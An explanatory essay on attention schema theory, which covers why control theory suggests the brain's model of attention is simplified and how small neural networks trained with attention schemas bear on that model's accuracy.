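# Why attention schema theory predicts simplified and partly inaccurate reports of attention

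## What does attention schema theory say, and what is a report of attention?

Attention schema theory is a theory of consciousness that the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano and his colleagues have developed since 2011. They propose that the brain controls its attention using a simplified internal model of that attention, the attention schema, and that when people say they are conscious of something, they are describing the content of this model. The name echoes the older idea of the body schema, the brain's automatic internal model of the body's shape and position, which helps it control movement. People with their eyes closed can usually tell that their left arm is raised, but they cannot feel where its muscles attach to the bone, because the body schema doesn't include that information. Graziano thinks people can likewise report some things about their own attention reliably but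 know nothing about others.

### Attention and awareness

Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, use "attention" to mean the whole competition among signals in the brain, not the everyday sense of an effort that a person makes. A signal that wins grows stronger and influences memory, decisions and movement more than competing signals do. A person attends to a thing when its representation wins. The competition starts in the circuitry of the eye and continues at every later stage. A very intense stimulus can win unaided, and a person's current goals can also affect the outcome by strengthening the signals that matter for the task and suppressing the rest. Some researchers use "attention" only for this goal-driven influence.

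Attention in this sense can move while the eyes stay still, so the direction of someone's gaze is only a rough guide to it. A memory or a thought can also win the competition, just as a sight or a sound can.

Awareness is what a person claims when saying that they consciously see, hear or think of something. Graziano and Webb use "awareness", "consciousness" and "subjective experience" interchangeably. To measure awareness, an experimenter might flash a faint shape on a screen, then ask a person which shape it was and whether they saw it or were guessing. The second answer measures subjective awareness, which the theory is meant to explain. People can answer the first question correctly without reporting awareness. Patients with the neurological condition blindsight say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they answer questions about objects there at well above chance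 and regard those answers as guesses. Awareness also need not be all or nothing. Attention comes in degrees, so Graziano and Webb expect a model of it to come in degrees too, and experimenters can ask for confidence ratings instead of a yes or a no.

Graziano and Webb's main example is a person looking at an apple. The apple's representation has won the competition against the rest of the scene, so the brain processes its shape and colour well. If nothing more happened, the person could report a round red apple but would have no basis for adding that they were aware of it. According to the theory, the brain builds a larger representation that links a model of the apple, a model of the self as a physical and mental agent, and a model of the attention that connects them. The last of these is the attention schema. Graziano and Webb liken it to a cartoon sketch in which the self takes hold of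 the apple and can then act on it. The schema leaves out neurons and competing signals. A person whose thinking draws on all three models will say something like "I am aware of the apple", and will struggle to say what the awareness is made of.

Colour is a more familiar case of the same simplification. An apple reflects a complicated spectrum of light, which the visual system reduces to red. The report "It's red" is good enough for a person to pick the right apple, but it is a poor description of the light.

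### From the process to the spoken report

Graziano (2024), in *Illusionism Big and Small*, explains in four steps how a process in the brain leads to a statement. He applies the steps first to an ordinary remark by a man called Bob, who sees an apple and says so, and then to Bob's claim that he experiences the apple.

| Step | Bob says there is a red apple | Bob says he has an experience of the apple |
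|---|---|---|
| Item 1: the real thing or process | The apple, reflecting light | Attention to the apple |
| Item 2: the automatic model | The visual system's model of the apple | The attention schema |
| Item 3: higher cognition | The thought that a red apple is there | The thought that he is experiencing it |
| Item 4: speech | The remark | The claim |

"Automatic" means that Bob cannot choose what his brain models. He cannot decide to have his visual system model a banana when he is looking at an apple, and Graziano holds that he has equally little choice about the model of his attention. The four steps do not establish that the second column begins with attention. Graziano considers six candidates for Item 1, including the possibility that there is no such item and the model depicts something that does not exist. In attention schema theory, Item 1 is attention.

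Graziano (2022) argues in *A conceptual framework for consciousness* that any information that comes out of a brain must have been in that brain, in a form that the systems for thinking and speaking can use. Having an experience is therefore not enough to explain why a person says they have one. His favourite illustration is the brain's blood flow, which has an intricate, constantly changing pattern. Nobody can introspect on that pattern, apparently because no model of it feeds into thought and speech.

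In *Consciousness and the attention schema* (2020), Graziano answers critics, including the philosopher David Rosenthal, who object that consciousness is something people have, not merely something they think or say they have. They argue that the theory explains how a machine comes to make a claim but not how a brain comes to be conscious. Graziano replies that even a real inner experience would have to become information before anyone could believe in it or mention it, and that this information would be simpler than the experience itself. This seems right about reports, and the critics need some such account too. The four steps do not settle the separate dispute over whether a full explanation of the reports would leave anything unexplained.

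The principle is also weaker than the theory, because it requires only that Bob's brain contain information about experience. That information can come from several sources, which affects what a spoken report can reveal.

In the 2020 version of the chain, Graziano stresses that information is lost at each step. The real arm is richer than the brain's model of it, the model is richer than what reaches higher cognition, and speech conveys less still. By 2024 he was comparing the chain to a game of telephone, where a message changes as it passes between players. Errors can arise at any step. The schema can represent attention as being on the wrong item, or omit some feature of attention. Higher cognition has only partial access to the schema and also draws on other sources, since Graziano grants that people add myth and cultural belief to what the automatic model provides. The speaker must then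 put the result into words, and English describes attention largely through metaphors drawn from hands and lamps.

A spoken report is therefore distinct from the schema. It may misstate something the schema represents correctly, or include accurate information that the schema lacks. A neuroscientist who says that her attention consists of signals competing in her cortex is correct, but she learned this from experiments. Similarly, people can read about cerebral blood flow and discuss it accurately without being able to sense it. Graziano calls speech an "imperfect throughput" for the contents of an internal model, but notes that it is one of the few easy ways to find out what such a model contains.

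### Where attention is and what attention is

A focus report is a statement by a person or a network about what it is attending to or using, such as "I was watching the ball and didn't notice the man behind it." People also make claims about what attention is, for instance that it is a kind of inner light they can point at things. To test the remark about the ball, an experimenter has to know which signals were winning the competition for processing at that moment, whereas testing the claim about the inner light requires knowing how attention works in general.

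In his 2022 paper, Graziano says the attention schema contains a description of attention's current state, along with predictions about how that state will change and how it will affect decisions, emotion, memory and behaviour. In 2020 he listed examples of what the description covers, including whether something captured attention or the person directed it, how wide and intense the attention is, and whether a distractor is drawing it away. He maintains that the schema holds no details of the attended object. When someone looks at a hamburger, the visual system models the hamburger, and the schema models the person's attention to it.

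Graziano imagines a scientist who questions Bob about his arm while Bob's eyes are closed. Bob says that the arm is now up in the air, which the scientist can check by looking. Graziano supposes that the brain's model of the arm is right about such things about 98% of the time, a figure he offers in passing and not as a measurement. Bob also says that he has an appendage about a metre long, with a joint in the middle and little sticks at the end. This is a fair outline of an arm, but it leaves out the muscles, blood vessels and bones, which Bob cannot describe however hard he introspects.

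The claim "I am aware of the apple" picks out an item and also describes the speaker's relation to it. Graziano assigns the words "am aware of" to the attention schema, and "I" and "the apple" to other models. The claim can be right about the item, because the apple really has won the competition for the speaker's attention, but misleading about the relation, because the intangible mental grasp that the speaker seems to have on the apple corresponds to nothing a neuroscientist would find. The theory therefore predicts that reports of where attention is will usually be right, with occasional slips, while reports of what attention is will always be sketchy and partly false. A test that gave both kinds of report a single accuracy score would hide this difference.

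### Attention in a transformer

Applying this to artificial networks requires a second sense of "attention". A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current chatbots, cuts its input into tokens, which are short pieces of text or patches of an image, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Transformer attention computes how much information each token takes from each of the tokens it can draw on. The network derives three more lists from every token, called a query, a key and a value. To compare two tokens, it multiplies the first token's query by the second token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A larger sum means a better match. The network scales these sums, converts them into weights that add up to one, and gives the first token a blend of all the values in proportion to the weights. Each layer runs several of these computations, known as heads, in parallel,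 and successive layers repeat the process. For a network, measured processing is what experimenters find it is prioritising or using. They can record the attention weights, or they can change an internal state without changing the input and see whether the output changes, which is called intervening. These methods can disagree, because a token with a large weight sometimes makes little difference to the output.

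Researchers dispute how closely transformer attention resembles attention in the brain. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, concede that the mechanisms may be quite different. They compare the two because both give selected features more influence over later processing and, through it, over behaviour. This similarity is enough for asking whether a network could usefully model its own attention, but it does not make transformer attention a schema. All the networks that Farrell and colleagues trained had transformer attention, but only some had an added component that learned to predict it, which is the counterpart of the attention schema. A transformer-based chatbot has attention by design, but whether it has anything like an attention schema is an open question.

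An experimenter can compare a person's or a network's report of its focus with the measured processing, but it is hard to know what a mismatch means. Graziano counts mismatches in the theory's favour. He wrote in 2020 that we know the arm schema exists because it occasionally fails to match the arm, and he reads occasional mismatches between attention and awareness in the same way. But a system that had no model of its attention and merely guessed would also be wrong sometimes, and right sometimes by luck or common sense. If an accurate report shows the model working and an inaccurate one shows that it is only a model, the theory appears to be safe whatever anyone says about their attention. It is then unclear how a wrong report can support a theory that predicts partly wrong reports.

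## Why would a brain model its own attention in a simplified way?

Inaccurate reports of attention can support the theory only if there is an independent reason to expect the brain's model to be simplified. Graziano and Webb find that reason in control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering complicated systems.

### The argument from control

The senses deliver far more information than the brain can process in depth, so the brain has to direct attention to whatever the current task requires. Outside events can interfere with this control. For example, a sudden bright light draws attention whatever the person is trying to do, much as a shove moves an arm. Graziano and Webb argue that the brain has to register such a disturbance before it can correct for it.

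Graziano and Webb use the arm to show what happens when the brain's model of something it controls is wrong or vague. Suppose something pushes a person's hand closer to a cup just before the person reaches for it. If the body schema, the brain's model of the body, doesn't register the push, the brain will choose muscle forces that suit the old position, and the hand will go too far and perhaps knock the cup over. If the arm is numb and out of sight, the schema becomes vague, and the person has trouble even holding the arm still. They expect something similar of attention. If the attention schema fails to register that a person's attention has gone to something, the person can still attend to it but should find it harder to pull attention away.

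A person can learn to reach for things by trying out muscle forces and repeating the ones that work, or by building a simplified model of how muscle forces move the arm and using it to work out the forces for a reach they have never made. Engineers call the second method "model-based control". The controller estimates the system's current state, predicts where each possible command would take it, issues the command whose predicted result is closest to the goal, and then uses feedback to correct its estimate. If the brain controls attention like this, the state is where attention is and how strongly it is focused there, and the commands are the signals that strengthen some representations and suppress others.

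One advantage of this arrangement is flexibility. Graziano and Webb stress that a model describes the current situation and leaves open what to do about it. The visual system's model of a coffee cup is useful whether a person wants to pick the cup up, reach past it or toss a penny into it. A model of attention could likewise serve whatever task comes next. It could also help people predict their own and others' behaviour. Someone on a diet who understands how attention works will stay away from the dessert tray, and someone on safari who notices a lion attending to them will get back in the car.

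Graziano also thinks the brain simplifies its model of attention because a simple model takes less time and energy. He notes that attention spreads in varying degrees over many signals at once and constantly changes, so a full account of its state would be extremely complex. That account would probably be out of date before the brain finished computing it. The schema therefore keeps the information needed to control attention and leaves out the neural machinery, which the brain doesn't need to represent in order to steer attention.

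Each of these steps is plausible, but together they show only that a model would help. An ordinary thermostat controls temperature well by turning the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, without estimating how fast the room loses heat. A model becomes more valuable when the system changes quickly, when corrections take time to work, or when the goal keeps changing. Attention seems to be like this, so a model of it would probably be useful. In 2015 Graziano and Webb made a stronger claim, calling an internal model "essential for efficient control" and concluding that the brain almost certainly has an attention schema. By 2022 Graziano was saying only that a controller benefits from a model of what it controls. The stronger claim needs a proof that good control requires a model, and psychologists and neuroscientists have often cited a theorem from 1970 as that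 proof.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator R that faces a system S. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. S covers the movements of the bird and the gun, and R covers what goes on in the hunter's brain. R and S together determine an outcome, Z. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcome varies as little as possible, which they measure by its entropy:

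H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied and more evenly spread. An optimal regulator makes this entropy, H(Z), as small as possible.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to a state s with action r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and these lead to different outcomes, z₁ and z₂. Shifting the frequencies of the two actions slightly, in the direction that makes the probabilities of z₁ and z₂ more unequal, would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator could not have been optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and a designer can keep one of them and discard the others without making regulation worse. The result is a regulator with exactly one action for each state, r = h(s), which Conant and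 Ashby call the simplest optimal regulator. They call it a model of the system because its actions are the system's states passed through the mapping h.

This claim is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Conant and Ashby concede that other regulators may do just as well without being models, but set them aside as unnecessarily complex. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. A brain that has to estimate its own attention from noisy signals lacks that knowledge.

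A bigger difficulty is that "model" means very little here. Erdogan (2021), in *good regulator theorem*, points out that reinforcement learning researchers would call h a policy, a rule that assigns actions to states. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so that every putt goes in. The simplest good regulator is then a putter fixed at an arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees. Because the angle never changes, it is trivially a function of the hole's location, so the putter is a model of that location by Conant and Ashby's definition.

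Under this definition, a fixed circuit that responds to every flash on the left by pushing attention to the right would count as a model of attention. Such a circuit might control attention well, but it need not contain any description of attention that thought or speech could use. Conant and Ashby allow for this, saying that a model may have "simply developed as the regulator was improved". Attention schema theory needs such a description, because it has to explain what people say about their awareness as well as how they steer their attention.

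Later results do not show that controlling attention requires a model of attention. Control theorists developed Conant and Ashby's theorem into a family of results known as the internal model principle. According to *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), a controller that can counteract outside influences contains, under suitable assumptions, a model of whatever produces them. For attention, that would be a model of the flashes and noises that disturb it, not of attention itself. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as signals arrive. Even when a system regulates its own internal state, these beliefs are about its environment. They can also be trivial. A doorstop counts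 as a good regulator, and its one unchanging "belief" is that the world is in a state where the door stays open. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that anyone designing a regulator should begin by building a model.

Thobani proposes a stricter definition, in which a genuine model must yield predictions about its target and some agent must use those predictions to guide its actions. A bicycle's suspension spring changes length as the ground rises and falls, and Thobani shows that it can meet the formal criteria of the internal model principle. But nothing in the bicycle uses the spring to predict the ground ahead, so it fails the stricter definition. An attention schema as Graziano describes it would qualify, because the brain would use it to predict what attention will do next. Thobani also lists a paper by Graziano and three colleagues among those that cite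 these theorems to support internal models.

Wentworth tries to repair the theorem instead. In his version the regulator receives information in two instalments and has to decide how much of the first to keep. He shows that it must store a model under four conditions:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
- It has to hold on to early information until it acts.
- Storage is costly, so it keeps as little as it can.
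- The later information can set it many different tasks, enough that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different actions in at least one of them.

What the controller stores must then be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the early information. The brain's control of attention seems to meet some of the conditions for this result. A flash can draw a person's attention before their goal changes and makes that a problem, the possible goals are many, and storing information takes energy. But the result also assumes perfect decisions, which a brain is unlikely to make, and it is unclear how much of the result holds without them.

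The repaired theorem also bears on how detailed the model should be. A regulator that stores as little as possible leaves out any difference that would never change its choice in any task. A person's tasks may well depend on whether attention is on the road or the radio, but not on which synapses carry the winning signal.

### Choosing what to leave out

This reasoning can be made into a rule. Let U(m) be how well a controller performs on average, over the situations it actually meets, when it relies on a model m. Let C(m) be the cost of computing m, storing it and keeping it up to date, in the same units. The best model is the one with the greatest value of

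V(m) = U(m) − C(m)

An extra detail in the brain's model of attention is useful only if it changes how the brain controls attention. The model should leave out any detail that takes resources to represent but doesn't change that control.

*Bayesian theories of consciousness* (Rorot, 2021) describes a proposal with a similar trade-off. Dołęga and Dewhurst place attention schema theory within predictive processing, an approach on which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. They argue that the schema has to be simple to balance complexity and accuracy properly. Rorot explains that this approach penalises complexity because a very detailed model risks fitting the random noise in its past input, which makes it less reliable when the input changes. So even a brain with energy to spare would have some reason to keep its models simple. But accuracy in this approach means how well the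 model predicts input, while U(m) measures how well the controller performs, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

In 2022, Mark Ho and colleagues tested the rule that people planning a route will represent an obstacle if doing so improves the plan enough to justify the effort. Participants planned routes through mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The ratings broadly followed the rule, with people reporting more awareness of the obstacles that mattered for a good route. The study is good evidence that people simplify selectively when they plan, but it concerned their representations of a maze, so it offers only an analogy for how the brain might represent its own attention.

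### Eight positions and two numbers

For example, suppose attention is spread over eight positions in a row, with weights that add up to one.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual weights | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Bell curve drawn from the two numbers | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Weights when attention is split | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

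Consider a model that keeps only two numbers from the first row. The centre is the average position, with each position counted in proportion to its weight:

1 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.05 + … + 8 × 0.02 = 4.15

The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how far the weight typically lies from the centre. The weighted average of the squared distances is about 1.61, and its square root is about 1.27.

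A controller can use these numbers to steer attention. If the next target is at position 6, attention has to move 1.85 positions to the right. If the task is to read one letter and ignore its neighbours, the spread shows how much the focus needs to narrow. The controller can also use the numbers to detect disturbances. If a flash at position 8 captures a fifth of all attention and the other weights shrink in proportion, the centre moves from 4.15 to 4.92 and the spread grows from 1.27 to 1.91. The controller can then tell that something has drawn attention to the right and that the focus needs to move back and narrow.

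The model has lost the shape of the distribution. The two numbers don't show that position 4 has almost twice the weight of position 5. They also don't show that the flash was at position 8, because a focus that had drifted right and broadened could give the same centre and spread. If the controller fills in the missing shape with a bell curve, it gets the second row of the table, which puts 0.31 at position 4 instead of 0.40 and 0.11 at position 6 instead of 0.06. This is close enough for most steering.

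Whether two numbers are the right amount depends on the resources needed to track each number. The full model needs seven numbers, because the eighth weight follows from the other seven. The usefulness scores below are invented for illustration.

| Model | Numbers kept | Usefulness | Value if each number costs 3 | Value if each number costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Centre only | 1 | 80 | 77 | 79.8 |
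| Centre and spread | 2 | 90 | 84 | 89.6 |
| All the weights | 7 | 92 | 71 | 90.6 |

The two-number model does much better than the full set of weights when the penalty for each number is 3, but the full set does better when the penalty is 0.2. The prediction of a simplified model therefore depends on detail requiring substantial resources and on most of it adding little to control. Both conditions seem likely to hold for a brain, which has vastly more than eight things to attend to. They less obviously hold for an artificial network, where storing a few more numbers may take very few resources. Researchers can look for the benefit directly by training networks with and without a model of their own attention, as Farrell and colleagues did.

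Suppose the person is watching two things at once, as in the last row of the first table. The centre is 4.5 and the spread is about 2.48. A controller that assumes a single patch of attention will place its middle between positions 4 and 5, which together hold only 4% of the weight. If the next target appears at position 4, the controller will calculate that attention is already almost on target and hardly move it. The spread gives some warning because it is larger than the 2.29 that perfectly even attention would produce, but a model built for a single focus cannot represent two.

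A richer model could use five numbers to describe attention: two centres, two spreads and the division of attention between the two places. This would be worth having if attention were often split. If splits were rare, a two-number model with one centre and one spread could still be more useful on average, and the controller would do better to accept occasional failures. A good model may therefore be systematically wrong in some situations because they are too rare to justify a more detailed model.

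### Coarse does not mean false

Graziano moves quickly from "simplified" to "inaccurate". One of the two principles behind his 2022 account is that the brain's models are never accurate, and Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a standard model of consciousness*, say that these models evolved to be efficient rather than accurate. But a summary can leave out almost everything and still be true. For example, the centre of the eight weights is 4.15, and the even coarser summary that positions 3 to 5 hold most of the attention is also true. Conant and Ashby mention a subway map on which only the connections are valid, and a passenger who relies on it only for connections will not go wrong.

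In Virgo and colleagues' theorem, a belief is the set of states the environment might be in. When a signal arrives, the regulator can rule out some of those states, but it may also "forget" by adopting a larger set than the evidence requires. Forgetting keeps a true belief true, because the larger set still contains the actual state. The theorem allows forgetting at every step, so a regulator can repeatedly discard information and still keep the system where it should be.

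A coarse model becomes false only when a further assumption is added to it. In the split-attention case, the centre of 4.5 is correct, but the controller wrongly treats it as the middle of a single patch, which the two numbers don't imply.

Graziano and colleagues use a city map as an example of a useful distortion, since a city is not made of coloured lines. People who can read maps know this, so the map would mislead only a reader who took every feature literally or assumed that the city contained nothing else. White light, another of Graziano's examples, is similar. The visual system represents it as bright and nearly colourless, which leaves the viewer uninformed about its mixture of wavelengths. Before Newton, people went further and wrongly believed that white light was pure, treating what the visual system leaves out as absent from the light.

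Graziano and Webb's argument needs the same extra step. They say that the attention schema leaves out neurons, synapses and signals, which fits the case for a simple model. They then say that it depicts a process with no physical basis. But a model can omit the mechanism of attention without depicting attention as having none, just as a subway map can omit streets without depicting a city that has none. On the control argument alone, one would expect people to say that they can't tell what their awareness is made of. The claim that it is made of nothing physical also requires the brain systems that use the schema to treat it as complete. They may well do so, because if introspection has no other source of information about attention, nothing in it would lead a person to suspect that something was missing. But this is an assumption about how higher cognition uses the schema, and it doesn't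 follow from control theory.

Judging a model by its usefulness minus the resources it takes to run allows the model to be false, because accuracy doesn't count separately. Some subway maps enlarge the crowded city centre and shrink the suburbs, which makes the distances wrong but the map easier to use. A brain could similarly arrive at a model that gives attention a property it doesn't have, if that property made attention easier to steer or the model less demanding to run.

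## What do small networks trained to control attention show about accuracy?

If the control argument is right, a brain needs a model of its attention that is good enough to control that attention, but the model may be far from exact. Several research groups have tested parts of this idea on small neural networks that control some form of attention. Experimenters can remove a network's model of its attention, scramble it or replace it with a perfect one, and then measure the effect.

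### A window that follows a ball

Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, trained a network to play a simple video game. A ball, shown as one black pixel, falls down a grid of 10 by 10 pixels in ten steps. It moves diagonally and then straight down, and the network cannot predict when it will change direction. At every step, the other pixels turn black or grey at random, except in a window of 3 by 3 pixels, and this noise makes the ball very hard to see outside the window. The window stands in for attention. It starts each game on the ball, much as a sudden movement catches a person's eye, and the network has to keep the window on the ball by moving it one pixel at a time. The network also moves a paddle along the bottom row to catch the ball.

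The network also received a second grid, on which a black square marked the window's current position. Wilterson and Graziano call this grid the attention schema. It gives the window's exact location but no information about the ball. It also doesn't show what the window does, so the network had to learn from experience that vision is clear inside the window.

The network gained half a point for every step with the ball in the window and lost half a point for every step without it, so the best possible tracking score was 5. After 150,000 training games it scored about 3.5, so the ball was in the window on roughly 8.5 of the ten steps. It caught about seven balls in ten. When Wilterson and Graziano blanked the second grid in a trained network, its performance fell sharply. When they trained new networks with the second grid blank from the start, the tracking score reached only about 0.4, or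 roughly 5.4 steps out of ten.

Wilterson and Graziano argue that these networks had the information they needed to succeed, because the window was visible on the screen as a clear patch in a field of noise. They concede that a larger network, or one with more training, might have learned to find it. The experiment therefore shows that an explicit model made the task much easier to learn for a network of this size. It can't show how accurate the model has to be, because every network had either a perfect copy of the window's position or no model at all.

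### A square that the agent could use as it liked

Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, changed the game so that the square on the second grid no longer followed the window. The square started each game in the window's position, and the agent, the network playing the game, then moved it as a separate action. The agent earned nothing for keeping the square on the window. Piefke and colleagues also removed the memory of earlier steps that Wilterson and Graziano's network had, so the square was one of the few traces of the past available to the agent. Because the ball always falls, they let the window and the square move only straight down or diagonally down.

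The maximum tracking reward in this version was 4, which implies eight scored steps.

| Condition | Tracking reward (maximum 4) | Steps with the ball in the window (of 8) | Catching reward (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent moves the square as it has learned to | 3.74 | 7.7 | 1.73 |
| Square is an exact copy of the window's position | 3.73 | 7.7 | 1.77 |
| Trained agent, square moves at random | 0.93 | 4.9 | −0.03 |
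| Trained agent, no square | −0.82 | 3.2 | −0.89 |
| Agent trained without a square | −0.39 | 3.6 | −0.84 |

The agent clearly relied on the square. Piefke and colleagues consider the random square a fairer test than removing the square, because the agent had never played without one. Even with the random square, the agent lost most of its tracking reward. But the agent that moved its own square did as well as the one with a perfect copy, as the small differences are within the margin of error.

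Piefke and colleagues tested what the square contained by training a separate network, a decoder, to work out the window's position from the square alone. The decoder was right 61% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a blind guess among the 64 possible positions of the window's centre.

Most of the gap between 61% and 1.6% comes from how the task is set up, not from what the agent learned. The square starts on top of the window, and both drop one row at every step, so the decoder can always tell the row. It can also tell the column at the start, and after one random move the square has about a one-in-three chance of having moved the same way as the window. When the square moved at random, the decoder still found the window 40% of the time. The agent's learning therefore accounts for the 21 percentage points between 40% and 61%, much less than the comparison with 1.6% suggests.

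The square was also too imprecise to give the window's position reliably, however it was read. If the error had been a constant offset, such as the square always staying one column to the left of the window, the decoder could have learned the offset and been right almost every time.

The agent could manage with this because it also had the screen. A decoder that used only the screen found the window 60% of the time, and one that used both the screen and the square found it 81% of the time. Suppose the noise leaves two clear patches, around columns 2 and 7. A square at column 6 is on neither patch, but it is closer to the one around column 7, which is enough to choose between them.

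### Why the square helped most in moderate noise

Piefke and colleagues trained agents at five levels of noise, from a clean screen to one that was entirely black outside the window. They measured how much reward each agent lost when its square moved at random. The loss was largest when each noisy pixel had a 50% chance of being black, and smaller when the chance was higher or lower.

A rough calculation helps to explain this. The window contains at most one black pixel, which is the ball. A patch of nine noisy pixels can pass for the window if it also has at most one black pixel. If each noisy pixel is black with probability p, the chance of this is

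(1 − p)⁹ + 9p(1 − p)⁸

For p = 0.25, each other possible place has about a 30% chance of looking like the window, so about 19 of the 63 would. For p = 0.5 the chance is about 2%, or roughly one other place, and for p = 0.75 it is about one in ten thousand. The calculation ignores patches that overlap the window, which are harder to rule out, but the trend is clear. The window stands out in heavy noise, so the agent hardly needs a separate record of where it is.

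With no noise, every patch looks clear and the window is invisible, but the agent can see the ball anywhere on the screen. If it keeps its window on the ball, it can probably infer the window's position from the ball's. The square matters most between these extremes, where the agent needs the window to find the ball but can't easily find the window. Adding the square helped the decoder most at p = 0.25, while the agent's reward depended on the square most at p = 0.5.

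One result fits less well: when the screen was black outside the window, randomising the square barely affected performance, but the decoder still learned more from the agent's square than from a random one. An agent can apparently acquire information about its attention that it has little use for.

### How far this supports an inexact model

Piefke and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from networks that controlling attention doesn't require an exact model. However, the agent with its own square and the agent with the perfect copy both earned more than 90% of the possible tracking reward, so a harder game might have shown an advantage for the exact copy. The agent also had no reason to save resources, since moving the square to the right place took no more effort than moving it to the wrong one. The experiment shows that a model's usefulness levels off before the model becomes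 exact, but not how many more resources a more precise model would need.

It is also unclear whether the square represented attention. The trained agent kept the ball in the window at nearly every step, so the ball was almost always within one column of the window's centre. A square that recorded the ball's position or direction would also have helped a decoder find the window, but it would be a model of the ball, not an attention schema in Graziano's sense. Experimenters could test this by pushing the window away from the ball mid-game and checking whether the square follows the window or the ball.

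### Models of transformer attention

A window with sharp edges is much simpler than transformer attention, which distributes weights over many tokens, so a model of transformer attention has much more to leave out. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) compared five designs that used this kind of attention. One had no recurrent network, which is a network that carries information from one step to the next. In three others, a recurrent network worked before attention, after it or alongside it. In the fifth, which Liu and colleagues regard as the attention schema, the recurrent network learned to predict the output of attention and also produced a mask that could switch off individual attention weights.

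Liu and colleagues tested the designs in two cooperative games. In one, a team of agents avoided ghosts that moved at random, and in the other, two agents cleaned a maze. The fifth design earned the highest rewards, but the researchers call its advantage marginal and their results preliminary.

One variant of the fifth design bears on accuracy. In the standard version, the agent chose its actions using the real output of attention. In the variant, it used the recurrent network's prediction of that output instead, and this was one of the two best of the several versions tested. An agent may therefore be able to act on an approximation of what its attention has selected. But the output of attention is a blend of information about the attended items, so a network that predicts it is modelling what the agent sees as well as how it attends. This makes it a different kind of model from the one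 Graziano describes.

Farrell and colleagues adapted the fifth design to images, training networks to tell apart two kinds of picture, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. In networks with a schema, 95% of the weight in training went to sorting the pictures and 5% to predicting the network's own attention. The schema did not significantly change how well the networks sorted pictures. Farrell and colleagues then gave some networks, the receivers, recordings of the attention weights of others, the senders. They had scrambled half of the recordings and trained the receivers to tell these from the genuine ones, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

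| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without a schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with a schema | 80.87% | 70.61% |
| Sender without a schema | 54.58% | 52.78% |

Giving the sender a schema made far more difference than giving the receiver one. Farrell and colleagues suggest that when a network learns to predict its own attention, that attention becomes more regular and so easier for other networks to recognise. They draw on *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024), in which Premakumar and colleagues found that networks became simpler when they had to predict the activity of their own inner layers.

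A game in which two networks coloured a picture together gave a similar result. Each pair earned a joint reward for colouring new pixels and lost some of it when both networks chose the same ones. Pairs earned 2.04 on average when both networks had a schema, 1.91 when one did, and 1.76 when neither did. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema gradually coloured more pixels, which suggests that it had learned to predict its partner.

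If this interpretation is right, a model can come to match attention because the model improves or because attention becomes easier to model. A network that has to predict its own attention might end up with a model that is both simple and nearly exact, so a simple model could still produce accurate reports. But the design doesn't show that prediction caused the change. The networks with a schema also had the mask, which sets some attention weights to zero, and the senders' recordings included its effects. Scrambling may be easier to detect in a pattern with many zeros. Testing networks with the mask but no training in self-prediction would help separate the effect of the mask from the effect of prediction.

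### Making the model coarse on purpose

Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, built a module that compresses the scores from which a transformer computes its attention weights, replaces the result with the nearest entries in a learned codebook, and rebuilds the scores from those entries. They call the entries attention schemas. Because the codebook is finite, the module can represent attention only coarsely and has to treat many slightly different patterns as the same.

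Transformers with the module usually did better than ordinary ones, but the size of the gain varied widely. In one test, the network saw images of three clusters of dots and had to judge either whether the clusters formed an equilateral triangle or whether most of them were in the upper half. The module raised accuracy from 78.66% to 96.71%. On a set of eye photographs, where the tasks were to detect different diseases, accuracy was 83.44% without the module and 83.46% with it. The 83.46% was the best result from three ways Saxena and colleagues tried of telling the network with the module which task to do. The other two gave 75.60% and 79.32%. They tried only one way for the ordinary transformer, so the comparison favours the module.

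The results were also mixed when Saxena and colleagues altered images slightly to make the networks misclassify them. With one method, the module lowered accuracy on a standard set of small colour photographs at every strength of alteration, but with another it helped on all four image sets.

The good results are only weak evidence that a coarse model of attention is enough. The module adds the rebuilt scores to the original ones, so the transformer still has the exact scores and uses the coarse version only to adjust them. Some of the benefit may also come from the module's extra parameters. A better test would remove the original scores and compare codebooks of different sizes to find where more detail stops helping.

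### What counts as a schema

The five experiments use the word "schema" for quite different things.

| Experiment | What "schema" refers to | What determines its content |
|---|---|---|
| Wilterson and Graziano | An exact map of the window's position | The experimenters |
| Piefke and colleagues | A square that carries information about the window | The agent's own moves |
| Liu and colleagues | A network that predicts attention's output and masks its weights | Training to predict that output |
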